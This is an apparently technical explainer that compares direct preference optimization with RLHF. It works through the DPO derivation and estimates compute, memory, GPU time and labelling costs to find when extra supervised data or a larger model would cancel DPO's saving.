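# Direct alignment and RLHF: how extra supervised data and larger models affect the cost advantage

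## Direct alignment, RLHF and the question of cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct alignment are two ways of training a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Both start from a base model, which has learned to predict text from a large corpus but has not been trained to follow instructions. In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct alignment methods fit the language model to the judgements with a single loss function, without a scoring model or reinforcement learning. The most widely used is direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023.

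Direct alignment is cheaper to run than RLHF. In the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert considers the lower barrier to experimenting to be direct alignment's most important effect. It is less clear whether direct alignment is also cheaper for a given quality of model. A direct method might need more supervised examples or a larger model to match RLHF's results, which could offset some or all of the saving. Judging this requires some knowledge of what the two pipelines share.

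### RLHF in three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that later work usually treats as standard. The team used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a family of assistants called InstructGPT.

The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them by minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.

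Next came the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, most of them written by SFT models. A ranking of four contains 6 preference pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, a preference pair being two responses to one prompt with a label that marks the better one. To turn pairs into scores, RLHF normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability

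$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model $r_\phi$ is a language model with a single number as its output, and its training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This loss uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The derivation of DPO depends on this fact.

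Reinforcement learning came last. The language model, now called the policy because the algorithm treats it as a probability distribution over responses, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels. The objective is

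$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy drifts to responses that score well but that people would not prefer. This last stage is much of the reason RLHF is considered expensive. It keeps three or four models in memory and generates new text throughout training, as *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) explains.

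In this pipeline, the SFT model generates most of the responses that people compare, provides the starting weights for both the reward model and the policy, and serves as the reference model in the penalty. A poor SFT stage can therefore harm RLHF as well as DPO.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to optimise the same penalised objective without a reward model or sampling during training.

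The derivation begins by finding the policy that maximises the objective for a given reward $r$. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$. With this as a normalising factor, the inner expectation becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and another probability distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is that other distribution:

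$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right).$$

The best policy is thus the reference model, reweighted. Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

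$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward of a response is now a log-ratio, the log of how much likelier the optimal policy makes the response than the reference model does, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains two language models and no reward model. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and taking the negative log-likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

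$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(x,y_w) - \beta\rho(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It is the reward-model loss again, with the log-ratio in place of the score.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response by 3. The gap between the log-ratios is then 5, the implied probability that people prefer the first response is $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.62, and the loss has fallen to about 0.47. The loss would be the same if both log-probabilities had fallen, the preferred response's by 1 and the rejected response's by 6. Lambert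 notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling further.

Training on the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs whose log-ratios are in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weights could make the model's text degenerate. DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry assumption, but they can still produce different policies on real data.

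DPO, like RLHF, takes its starting weights and reference model from an SFT model when one exists. When none exists, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune the base model on the preferred responses from the preference pairs and use the result as the reference. They did this in their dialogue experiment, which trained Pythia-2.8B, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 dialogues. That run included an SFT stage but used no supervised data beyond the preference data. An SFT stage and a separate SFT dataset are different expenses, so a claim about one does not apply to the other.

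### Other direct methods

Lambert identifies *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), rather than DPO, as the first direct alignment method. It stops widening the gap between two responses once the gap reaches a set margin, and it keeps an SFT term in the loss. Azar and colleagues then proposed identity preference optimization (IPO). According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they worried that DPO may be too weakly regularised and converge on a single response, so they gave the gap a fixed target.

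Three more methods followed in 2024. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only single responses marked good or bad, rather than pairs, and bases its loss on Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) adds a penalty based on the odds of generating each response to the ordinary SFT loss. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) replaces DPO's log-ratio with the policy's average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to score higher by a margin.

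In the table, $s$ is the policy's log-probability for a response, $\bar{s}$ is $s$ divided by the number of tokens in the response, and $o$ is the response's log-odds, computed from $\bar{s}$. The term $\rho$ is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, so any loss that contains it needs a reference model. The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred response and the other one.

| Method | Loss on one example | Reference model | Separate SFT stage |
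|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l)$ | Yes | Yes |
| IPO | $\big(\rho_w - \rho_l - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$ | Yes | Yes |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\ \delta - s_w + s_l) - \lambda s_w$ | No | Yes |
| KTO | $1-\sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))$ if good, $1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho))$ if bad, with $z_0$ an estimate of the KL divergence | Yes | Optional if the base model is good enough |
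| ORPO | $-\bar{s}_w - \lambda\log\sigma(o_w - o_l)$ | No | No |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\bar{s}_w - \beta\bar{s}_l - \gamma)$ | No | Yes |

The entries for KTO and ORPO in the last column are their developers' claims, and they mean different things. ORPO has no separate SFT stage because SFT is the first term of its loss, so the model still learns to reproduce the preferred responses. KTO's loss has no such term, so a developer who skips SFT before KTO does no SFT at all. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the claim for ORPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, they moved the SFT term out of the ORPO loss into a separate stage and concluded that this stage was essential for the best results.

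### What the claim says

Gorbatovski and colleagues describe direct alignment as a replacement for the reward model and the reinforcement learning that keeps the SFT phase. If a developer would collect 13,000 demonstrations for either pipeline, those demonstrations add nothing to the difference between the two bills. Only supervised data beyond what RLHF would need for the same quality counts against the direct method. Discussions of the subject tend to merge three questions:

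1. Does a direct method need SFT at all?
2. Does it need more SFT data than RLHF does to reach the same quality?
3. Does the extra data cost more than the direct method saves?

A direct method may fail badly without SFT and still need no more of it than RLHF. It may need more and still come out cheaper. Let $n_D(q)$ and $n_R(q)$ be the numbers of SFT examples with which a direct method and RLHF reach quality $q$, let $c$ be the cost of obtaining one example and training on it, and let $S$ be what the direct method saves by having no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Extra SFT data uses up the whole saving when

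$$c\,\big(n_D(q) - n_R(q)\big) \ge S,$$

and the break-even point is $S/c$ extra examples.

Running DPO with and without SFT shows whether DPO needs it, but provides no evidence about RLHF. Comparisons that give both methods the same SFT model are more informative. Rafailov and colleagues did this for summarisation, and Hong and colleagues did it with small models. If DPO matches PPO from the same start, it needs no extra SFT data at that level of quality. If it falls short, the gap alone does not show whether more SFT data would close it, or how much that would cost. Answering those questions requires varying the SFT data under both methods.

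*Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) comes close to making the claim about supervised data. It says that methods without reinforcement learning "require significant data" to build a robust SFT model, and that this limits how far they scale, but it doesn't say they need more data than RLHF. The paper introduces a rival method that merges SFT with preference training, and compares it with SFT and other direct methods but not with an RLHF model. This method also needs supervised data, since each training example includes a reference answer as well as a preference pair.

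Other statements that sound like the claim are about whether SFT is needed, not about cost. Ethayarajh and colleagues hold that DPO always requires SFT for its best results. Hong and colleagues call SFT "imperative" for preference training to converge, but they also point out that reinforcement learning methods use an SFT model to keep their updates stable.

Model size raises the same three questions: whether a direct method works only above some size, whether it needs a larger model than RLHF to reach the same quality, and whether the larger model costs more than the method saves. The difference is that a developer pays for SFT data once, whereas a larger model costs more at every stage of training and for each response it generates after release.

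The half of the claim about model size is harder to attribute to any source and is better treated as a question that the evidence raises. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. Ethayarajh and colleagues come closest to a statement about size. They report that KTO can do without SFT when the base model is good enough, as it was for Llama models of 13 and 30 billion parameters, but they do not claim that RLHF would work with a smaller model. If their result holds more widely, size and supervised data are partly substitutes, and adding the full cost of both to a direct method would count the same shortfall twice.

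## What each pipeline costs in compute, memory and labelled data

Finding the break-even point $S/c$ requires estimating the saving $S$ and the cost $c$ of one more SFT example. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of the compute in both. An SFT example also has to be written, and when people write it, the writing costs thousands of times more than the compute.

### Counting operations

Engineers usually count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A language model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ FLOPs to read or write one token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about $6N$ FLOPs, with $2N$ for this forward pass and $4N$ for a backward pass that computes how each parameter should change. These estimates ignore the attention mechanism's comparisons between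 tokens, which add little at 1,000 tokens but grow with the square of the sequence length.

Suppose that every sequence, prompt and response together, has $T$ tokens, and that all the models in a pipeline are the same size. One SFT example then costs $6NT$. For a preference pair, DPO trains the policy on both sequences and also runs the frozen reference model over both. Reward-model training has no reference model:

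$$C_{\mathrm{DPO}} = 2\cdot 6NT + 2\cdot 2NT = 16NT, \qquad C_{\mathrm{RM}} = 2\cdot 6NT = 12NT.$$

PPO has more steps. The policy generates a response, which is then processed by the reference model, the reward model and a fourth model, the value model or critic. The value model predicts the final reward from each point in the response. PPO compares this prediction with the outcome to determine which tokens to make more likely, then trains both the policy and the value model. Some implementations train on each batch of responses several times before generating new ones, without repeating the generation or scoring. The table gives the compute for one sampled response in units of $NT$.

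| Operation | One pass | Four passes | One pass, no value model | Four passes, no value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy generates the response | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reference model reads it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward model reads it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value model reads it | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Training the policy | 6 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| Training the value model | 6 | 24 | – | – |
| **Total** | **20** | **56** | **12** | **30** |

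*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) describes a PPO setup that splits 512 sampled responses into four mini-batches and makes one update on each. The four updates together make one pass over the data, not four.

The columns without a value model correspond to later algorithms such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. GRPO uses less compute per response but needs more responses. With eight responses per prompt and one pass, each prompt takes $96NT$ of compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) uses a similar count for GRPO, with separate terms for generation, policy updates and the reward model. The reward-model term disappears when a fixed rule, such as a check against a known answer, supplies the reward.

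### A worked example

The example uses a model of 8 billion parameters and sequences of 1,000 tokens, so $NT$ is $8\times10^{12}$. Both pipelines start with 200,000 SFT examples and have the same 60,000 preference pairs. PPO samples 60,000 responses, and training makes one pass over each dataset. The figures are in units of $10^{18}$ FLOPs.

| Stage | DPO pipeline | RLHF, one PPO pass | RLHF, four PPO passes |
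|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.60 | 9.60 | 9.60 |
| Reward model | – | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| DPO or PPO | 7.68 | 9.60 | 26.88 |
| **Total** | **17.28** | **24.96** | **42.24** |

DPO saves $7.68\times10^{18}$ FLOPs over PPO with one pass, which happens to equal the compute used in the DPO stage. Training on one SFT example takes $4.8\times10^{13}$ FLOPs, so the saving is enough to train on 160,000 extra examples. With four PPO passes, the saving rises to about $2.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, enough for 520,000 examples. Without a value model, these example counts halve to 80,000 and 260,000.

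The size of the model and the length of the sequences cancel out of this calculation. For $P$ preference pairs and $R$ sampled responses, with $a$ standing for the PPO total in the first table, the number of extra SFT examples at break-even is

$$\frac{12P + aR - 16P}{6} = \frac{aR - 4P}{6}.$$

The number of responses PPO samples therefore has the largest effect in the formula, and 60,000 is a modest number. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports experiments on two dialogue datasets that ran PPO for five epochs, sampling new responses in each, and DPO for two. Applied to 60,000 prompts and pairs, those settings require $112NT$ per prompt for RLHF, including the reward model, and $32NT$ for DPO, which puts the break-even point at 800,000 SFT examples. Repeated passes over the SFT data lower the break-even point, so training on each example three times cuts it to a third.

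### Paying for a larger model

If the DPO pipeline uses a model $k$ times as large, every stage needs $k$ times as much compute, including the SFT that both pipelines share, so the total is $k \times 17.28$ in the units of the table. This equals RLHF's total when $k$ is 24.96/17.28, or about 1.4. With four PPO passes, the totals are equal when $k$ is about 2.4. DPO could therefore use a model of 11.6 billion parameters, or 19.6 billion in the second case, with no more training compute than RLHF needs for 8 billion.

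That margin shrinks as the shared SFT stage grows. With a million SFT examples in both pipelines and one PPO pass, using a model 14% larger cancels the saving. A developer with a fixed budget has to train a larger model for less time. In Wilhelm and Kao's experiments, which held compute roughly constant, a 7-billion-parameter model got about a fifth as many update steps as a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

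A larger model also uses more compute for every token it serves, and this extra compute grows without limit as the model is used. Suppose the DPO model is 10% larger, at 8.8 billion parameters. Training it takes an extra $1.73\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, which leaves $5.95\times10^{18}$ of the saving. Every token that the released model reads or writes takes another $2 \times 0.8\times10^{9} = 1.6\times10^{9}$ FLOPs, so the rest of the saving is gone after about 3.7 billion tokens, or 3.7 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. That is few for a popular product but many for a research model. With four PPO passes, the saving lasts for about 14.5 billion tokens.

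These figures exclude pretraining. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about $4.8\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, so a model 10% larger adds $4.8\times10^{21}$, more than 600 times what DPO saves in the one-pass example. A developer who pretrains a larger model only to make DPO work as well as RLHF therefore uses far more compute than DPO saves. A developer choosing between base models that others have already released spends no compute on pretraining, so the relevant figures are the 1.4 and the serving cost.

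### InstructGPT's compute

Ouyang and colleagues give InstructGPT's training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or $8.64\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the PPO model took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The PPO figure is for a version that also trained on pretraining text during reinforcement learning, to keep the model from losing other skills, so plain PPO would have used less compute.

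Even 60 petaflop/s-days is only 1.6% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining a version with 2% more parameters on the same text would have added more compute than the whole PPO stage used. At that scale, a direct method could not have saved enough compute to pretrain a new, larger base model.

People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful to their users than a 100-fold increase in size. The larger model had no fine-tuning, while the smaller one had both SFT and reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that post-training is worth the resources it takes. It doesn't show how model size trades off against the choice between RLHF and DPO, because DPO did not yet exist and part of the small model's advantage came from SFT, which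 DPO also uses.

InstructGPT also departed from the assumption that all the models are the same size. Its reward models all had 6 billion parameters, because this saved a lot of compute and because training at 175 billion could be unstable. The value model was initialized from the reward model, so it was small too. At these proportions, the reward and value terms become very small, and the reward model and one-pass PPO together take about $11NT$ operations per prompt, where $N$ is the size of the policy. DPO still takes $16NT$, because its reference model has to be as large as its policy. DPO would then need more operations than RLHF, leaving no saved compute to use on more data or a larger model. With four PPO passes, RLHF takes about $29NT$, and DPO again needs less compute. However, a small reward model may score responses less accurately, which these counts don't reflect.

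### From operations to hours

FLOPs are a poor guide to how much GPU time PPO takes, because a GPU generates text much less efficiently than it trains. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Nvidia's software for training models with PPO, DPO and related methods. It reports timings for PPO with a policy and a value model of 70 billion parameters each, on 96 H100 GPUs. A step took 53.7 seconds, including 35.8 for generation and 8.5 for the training update. By the count above, generating a response takes a third as many operations as training the policy on it, so each operation took nearly 13 times as long during generation.

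A model generates a response one token at a time. Each token needs its own forward pass, which must fetch the model's weights from memory, and the processor spends much of its time waiting for them. In training, the whole response already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens at once. According to the formal analysis in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), PPO and GRPO both still require token-by-token generation, while DPO does not, and its hardware demands are much closer to those of SFT.

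If generation takes 13 times its nominal compute, one-pass PPO rises from $20NT$ to about $43NT$ per response, and the break-even point in the worked example rises from 160,000 SFT examples to roughly 390,000. These figures assume well-optimised software. When Shen and colleagues removed their specialised generation engine, the same step took 372 seconds, almost seven times as long. Generation also takes a larger share of the time when the model no longer fits on one machine. With Llama 3.1 405B on 1,008 GPUs, generation took 140 of the 165 seconds in a step.

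Dropping the value model also reduces measured time by less than it reduces the compute count. The count falls by 40%, from $20NT$ to $12NT$, but *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that a batch on two GPUs took 14.1 minutes with PPO and 12.85 with GRPO, a cut of 9%. This is probably because both algorithms spend most of their time generating. Replacing PPO with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm therefore gives only a small part of the saving from DPO.

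Direct comparisons of PPO and DPO show wider gaps than the count, which gives ratios of 1.25 to 1 for one PPO pass and 3.5 to 1 for four, leaving out the reward model. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how one team trained a family of open models, PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers, usually with eight GPUs each) and DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO therefore used about 14 times as many node-hours. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives figures for a 13-billion-parameter model and about 60,000 preference pairs. PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips and the reward model took about ten hours, while DPO took nine hours. The team trained on blocks of either 128 or 256 chips, so RLHF used about 18 times as many chip-hours as DPO if DPO ran on 128 chips, or about 9 times as many if it ran on 256.

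Earlier and less careful comparisons lie around or above this range. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 730 A100 GPU-hours for PPO and 65 for offline methods on 100,000 samples, though its PPO system had little optimisation. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024), PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model took 95 to 120 hours on eight H100s, while the paper's own offline method, which isn't DPO, took 54 minutes. That gap of more than 100 to 1 is probably due as much to slow generation software as to the algorithm. A factor of about 10 to 20 seems fair for ordinary setups of the period, and better generation software reduces it.

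In at least some setups, training hours also grow more slowly with model size than FLOPs do. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO on 64 H100s took 61 hours with a model of 0.8 billion parameters and 90 hours with one of 9 billion, so a model 11 times larger took about 1.5 times as long. Part of the time went to judging responses and moving data, which need not take longer with a larger policy. Sampling more responses had a larger effect. In a variant of the same setup, doubling their number increased the smaller model's run from 61 hours to 119. In the reinforcement learning stage, a larger model may therefore increase training time by less than the factor $k$ implies. There is less reason to expect this in a DPO pipeline, which doesn't generate or judge responses during training.

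The last omission is tuning. Developers rarely train only once, because they have to find a learning rate, a value of $\beta$ and other settings. The experiments in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) used 1,578 H100 GPU-hours to train 8-billion-parameter models and another 500 to evaluate them. Assuming eight GPUs per node, the training time would cover nearly 50 DPO runs of the length in *Tulu 3*. An ordinary project would need far fewer runs, since these experiments were designed to map the effects of the settings. Still, each run adds to the difference in compute between the methods. The *Tulu 3* team did most of its preference experiments with DPO because repeating reward-model training and PPO took more compute.

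### Memory

PPO normally holds all four of its models in memory and trains two of them, while DPO holds two and trains one. Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common setup needs 18 bytes per parameter during training: 2 for the weight, 4 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A parameter in a frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for its weight.

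With 8-billion-parameter models, the weights and optimiser take up 144 GB of memory for SFT, 160 GB for DPO and 320 GB for PPO, excluding the memory needed to process the text. That would fill two 80 GB GPUs under DPO and four under PPO. A DPO developer can save a little more memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once before training, since neither the data nor the reference model changes. Training then needs only the policy.

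The measured gap is smaller than the byte count implies, as expected when part of the memory holds text rather than weights. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025), standard PPO used 41.4 GB on each of eight A100s. A variant with three models that trained only the policy used 27.5 GB, about a third less. By the byte count, it should have used 45% less.

Engineers can reduce PPO's memory requirements. Shen and colleagues keep the policy and the reference model in one job and swap their weights in and out of the GPU, since the two never need to run at the same time. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. It cut the number of 80 GB GPUs needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model with another alignment method from 32 to 8. LoRA also works for DPO, so it narrows the gap in gigabytes between the two methods but doesn't close it. Memory was a serious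 enough problem in 2023 that *Efficient RLHF*, a paper about reducing PPO's memory use, left PPO with full fine-tuning out of its experiments because of the method's "extreme cost".

Memory requirements set the minimum hardware a developer needs, so they are hard to convert into a number of SFT examples. A developer with a single small server may be able to run DPO but not PPO, in which case the break-even calculation doesn't apply.

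### The price of labels

Direct alignment and RLHF have the same labelling cost when they use the same data. If a direct method needs extra SFT examples, its labelling cost is higher because someone has to write each one.

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) put the compute cost of training at from \$0.00002 per example for SFT on a 1-billion-parameter model to \$0.0003 for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. They price human annotation at \$0.50 to \$1 per example, three to five orders of magnitude more. Synthetic annotation, in which another language model writes the response, costs them about \$0.001 per example.

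In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) report what they paid for synthetic data on school mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote SFT examples for \$0.0023 each and judged preferences for \$0.0011 each. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for \$1.75 an hour, which comes to \$0.000175 per example rather than the \$0.00001 they print. The corrected figure falls within the range that Wang and colleagues give. A synthetic SFT example therefore cost about 13 times as much to obtain as to train on, so compute is a small but not negligible part of the total cost.

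Both papers take their prices for human labels from the same earlier sources, a 2021 estimate of \$0.50 to \$1 per written example and a reported price of \$0.67 per preference judgement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. These prices also look low for long or expert answers. If labels cost more, it would take less extra human data to cancel the saving.

To compare these prices with the saving, the saving has to be in dollars too. Three estimates cover a wide range:

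- In the worked example, DPO saves as much compute as the DPO stage uses. At \$0.0003 a pair, 60,000 pairs cost \$18. This is probably too low, because Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA.
- Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Alignment of Language Models via Quality-Aware Self-Refinement*, ran DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model and the public Anthropic dialogues in 16.8 A100 GPU-hours. Scaled up by the FLOP formula to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens, that is about 33 GPU-hours for 60,000 pairs, or \$100 at an assumed \$3 an hour.
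- The *Tulu 3* timings put the difference at 52 node-hours. With eight GPUs to a node and the same hourly price, that comes to about \$1,250. It is the only one of the three that reflects how slowly PPO generates text.

The next table divides each saving by the full cost of an extra SFT example, including the cost of training on it.

| Estimated saving | Extra human examples at break-even | Extra synthetic examples at break-even |
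|---|---|---|
| \$18 | 18 to 36 | about 7,500 |
| \$100 | 100 to 200 | about 34,000 |
| \$1,250 | 1,250 to 2,500 | about 430,000 |

If DPO needed only a fifth more human demonstrations than InstructGPT's 13,000, the extra demonstrations would cost more than even the highest of these savings on a single run. Both pipelines also need preference data, and 60,000 human judgements at \$0.67 each cost about \$40,000. The difference in compute cost between DPO and PPO is at most 3% of that.

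With synthetic data, whether direct alignment stays cheaper depends on how efficiently PPO runs. An extra 50,000 synthetic examples cost about \$115, which is more than the whole saving by the first two estimates but less than a tenth of it by the third. If suitable SFT data already exist and are free to use, the only extra cost is training, and the break-even point returns to the 160,000 examples of the worked example, or about 2 million on the *Tulu 3* timings.

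Repeated runs favour DPO, because a developer buys labels once but pays for computing every time. Over twenty tuning runs at the *Tulu 3* rates, DPO would save about \$25,000, enough to buy 25,000 to 50,000 human examples. A research group that experiments constantly may spend less overall with DPO even if it has to buy more demonstrations, while a company that trains once on human data may not. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Raghavendra and colleagues price the engineers' time, which could easily cost more than all the computing in these examples.

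If either more data or a larger model would close a gap in quality, the choice between them depends partly on price. Ten thousand human demonstrations cost at least \$5,000. Moving from 8 to 8.8 billion parameters adds about \$22 to training at the computing price behind the \$100 estimate, provided the larger base model already exists. It also adds roughly \$270 per billion tokens served, if generation in service is as slow per operation as Shen and colleagues measured in training. The larger model would therefore remain cheaper than human demonstrations until it had served about 18 billion tokens. Ten thousand synthetic demonstrations cost \$23, so the larger model would lose its price advantage over them almost as soon as people began to use it.

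## Theory: why a direct method depends on its starting model

In the derivation of DPO, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, so neither should need a better SFT model than the other. That conclusion rests on assumptions about the preference data, the reference model and the size of the policy. Most theoretical results on what happens when these assumptions fail imply that DPO is more dependent on its starting model. None of them gives the number of extra SFT examples that DPO would need.

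### Responses that appear in no pair

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* proves that the policies PPO can reach are only some of those that minimise the DPO loss. The theorem assumes that the reward model has the lowest possible loss on the preference data, that PPO finds the best policy for that reward model, and that DPO finds a policy with the lowest possible DPO loss.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO, which replaces the reward with the optimal policy's log-ratios. The DPO loss of PPO's policy therefore equals the reward model's loss, which is already at its minimum. No policy can achieve a lower loss, because each policy's log-ratios define a reward function that reward-model training could have produced.

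One counterexample is enough for the second half. In it, a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains a single pair, in which people preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$.

| Probability of each response | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is

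$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$, however small $a$ is. A policy that puts 0.9 on $y_3$ can therefore reach the minimum, although nobody has compared $y_3$ with anything. PPO cannot produce that policy, because it multiplies each reference probability by some factor and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

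A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so suppose instead that the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly. The DPO loss does not change, so the same policy still minimises it. PPO can now also make $y_3$ nine times as likely as $y_1$, but only if the reward model scores $y_3$ higher by about $6.1\beta$, or 0.61 when $\beta$ is 0.1. With a reference probability of one in a billion, the score would have to be higher by about $22\beta$. PPO's protection is therefore strongest against responses that are very unlikely under the SFT model, and a bad enough reward model can overcome it.

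The theorem also concerns which policies minimise the loss, and training may not find the worst of them. In the paper's simulation, which had eight prompts and eight responses, one response was missing from the data, and DPO raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some missing responses too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low. Neither the theorem nor the simulation shows how the size of the problem depends on the amount of data or compute.

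### Coverage and the KL penalty

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer one response to another 100% of the time only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite, so the three-response example is unrealistic. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the example with bounded rewards and a policy that has learned those rewards almost perfectly.

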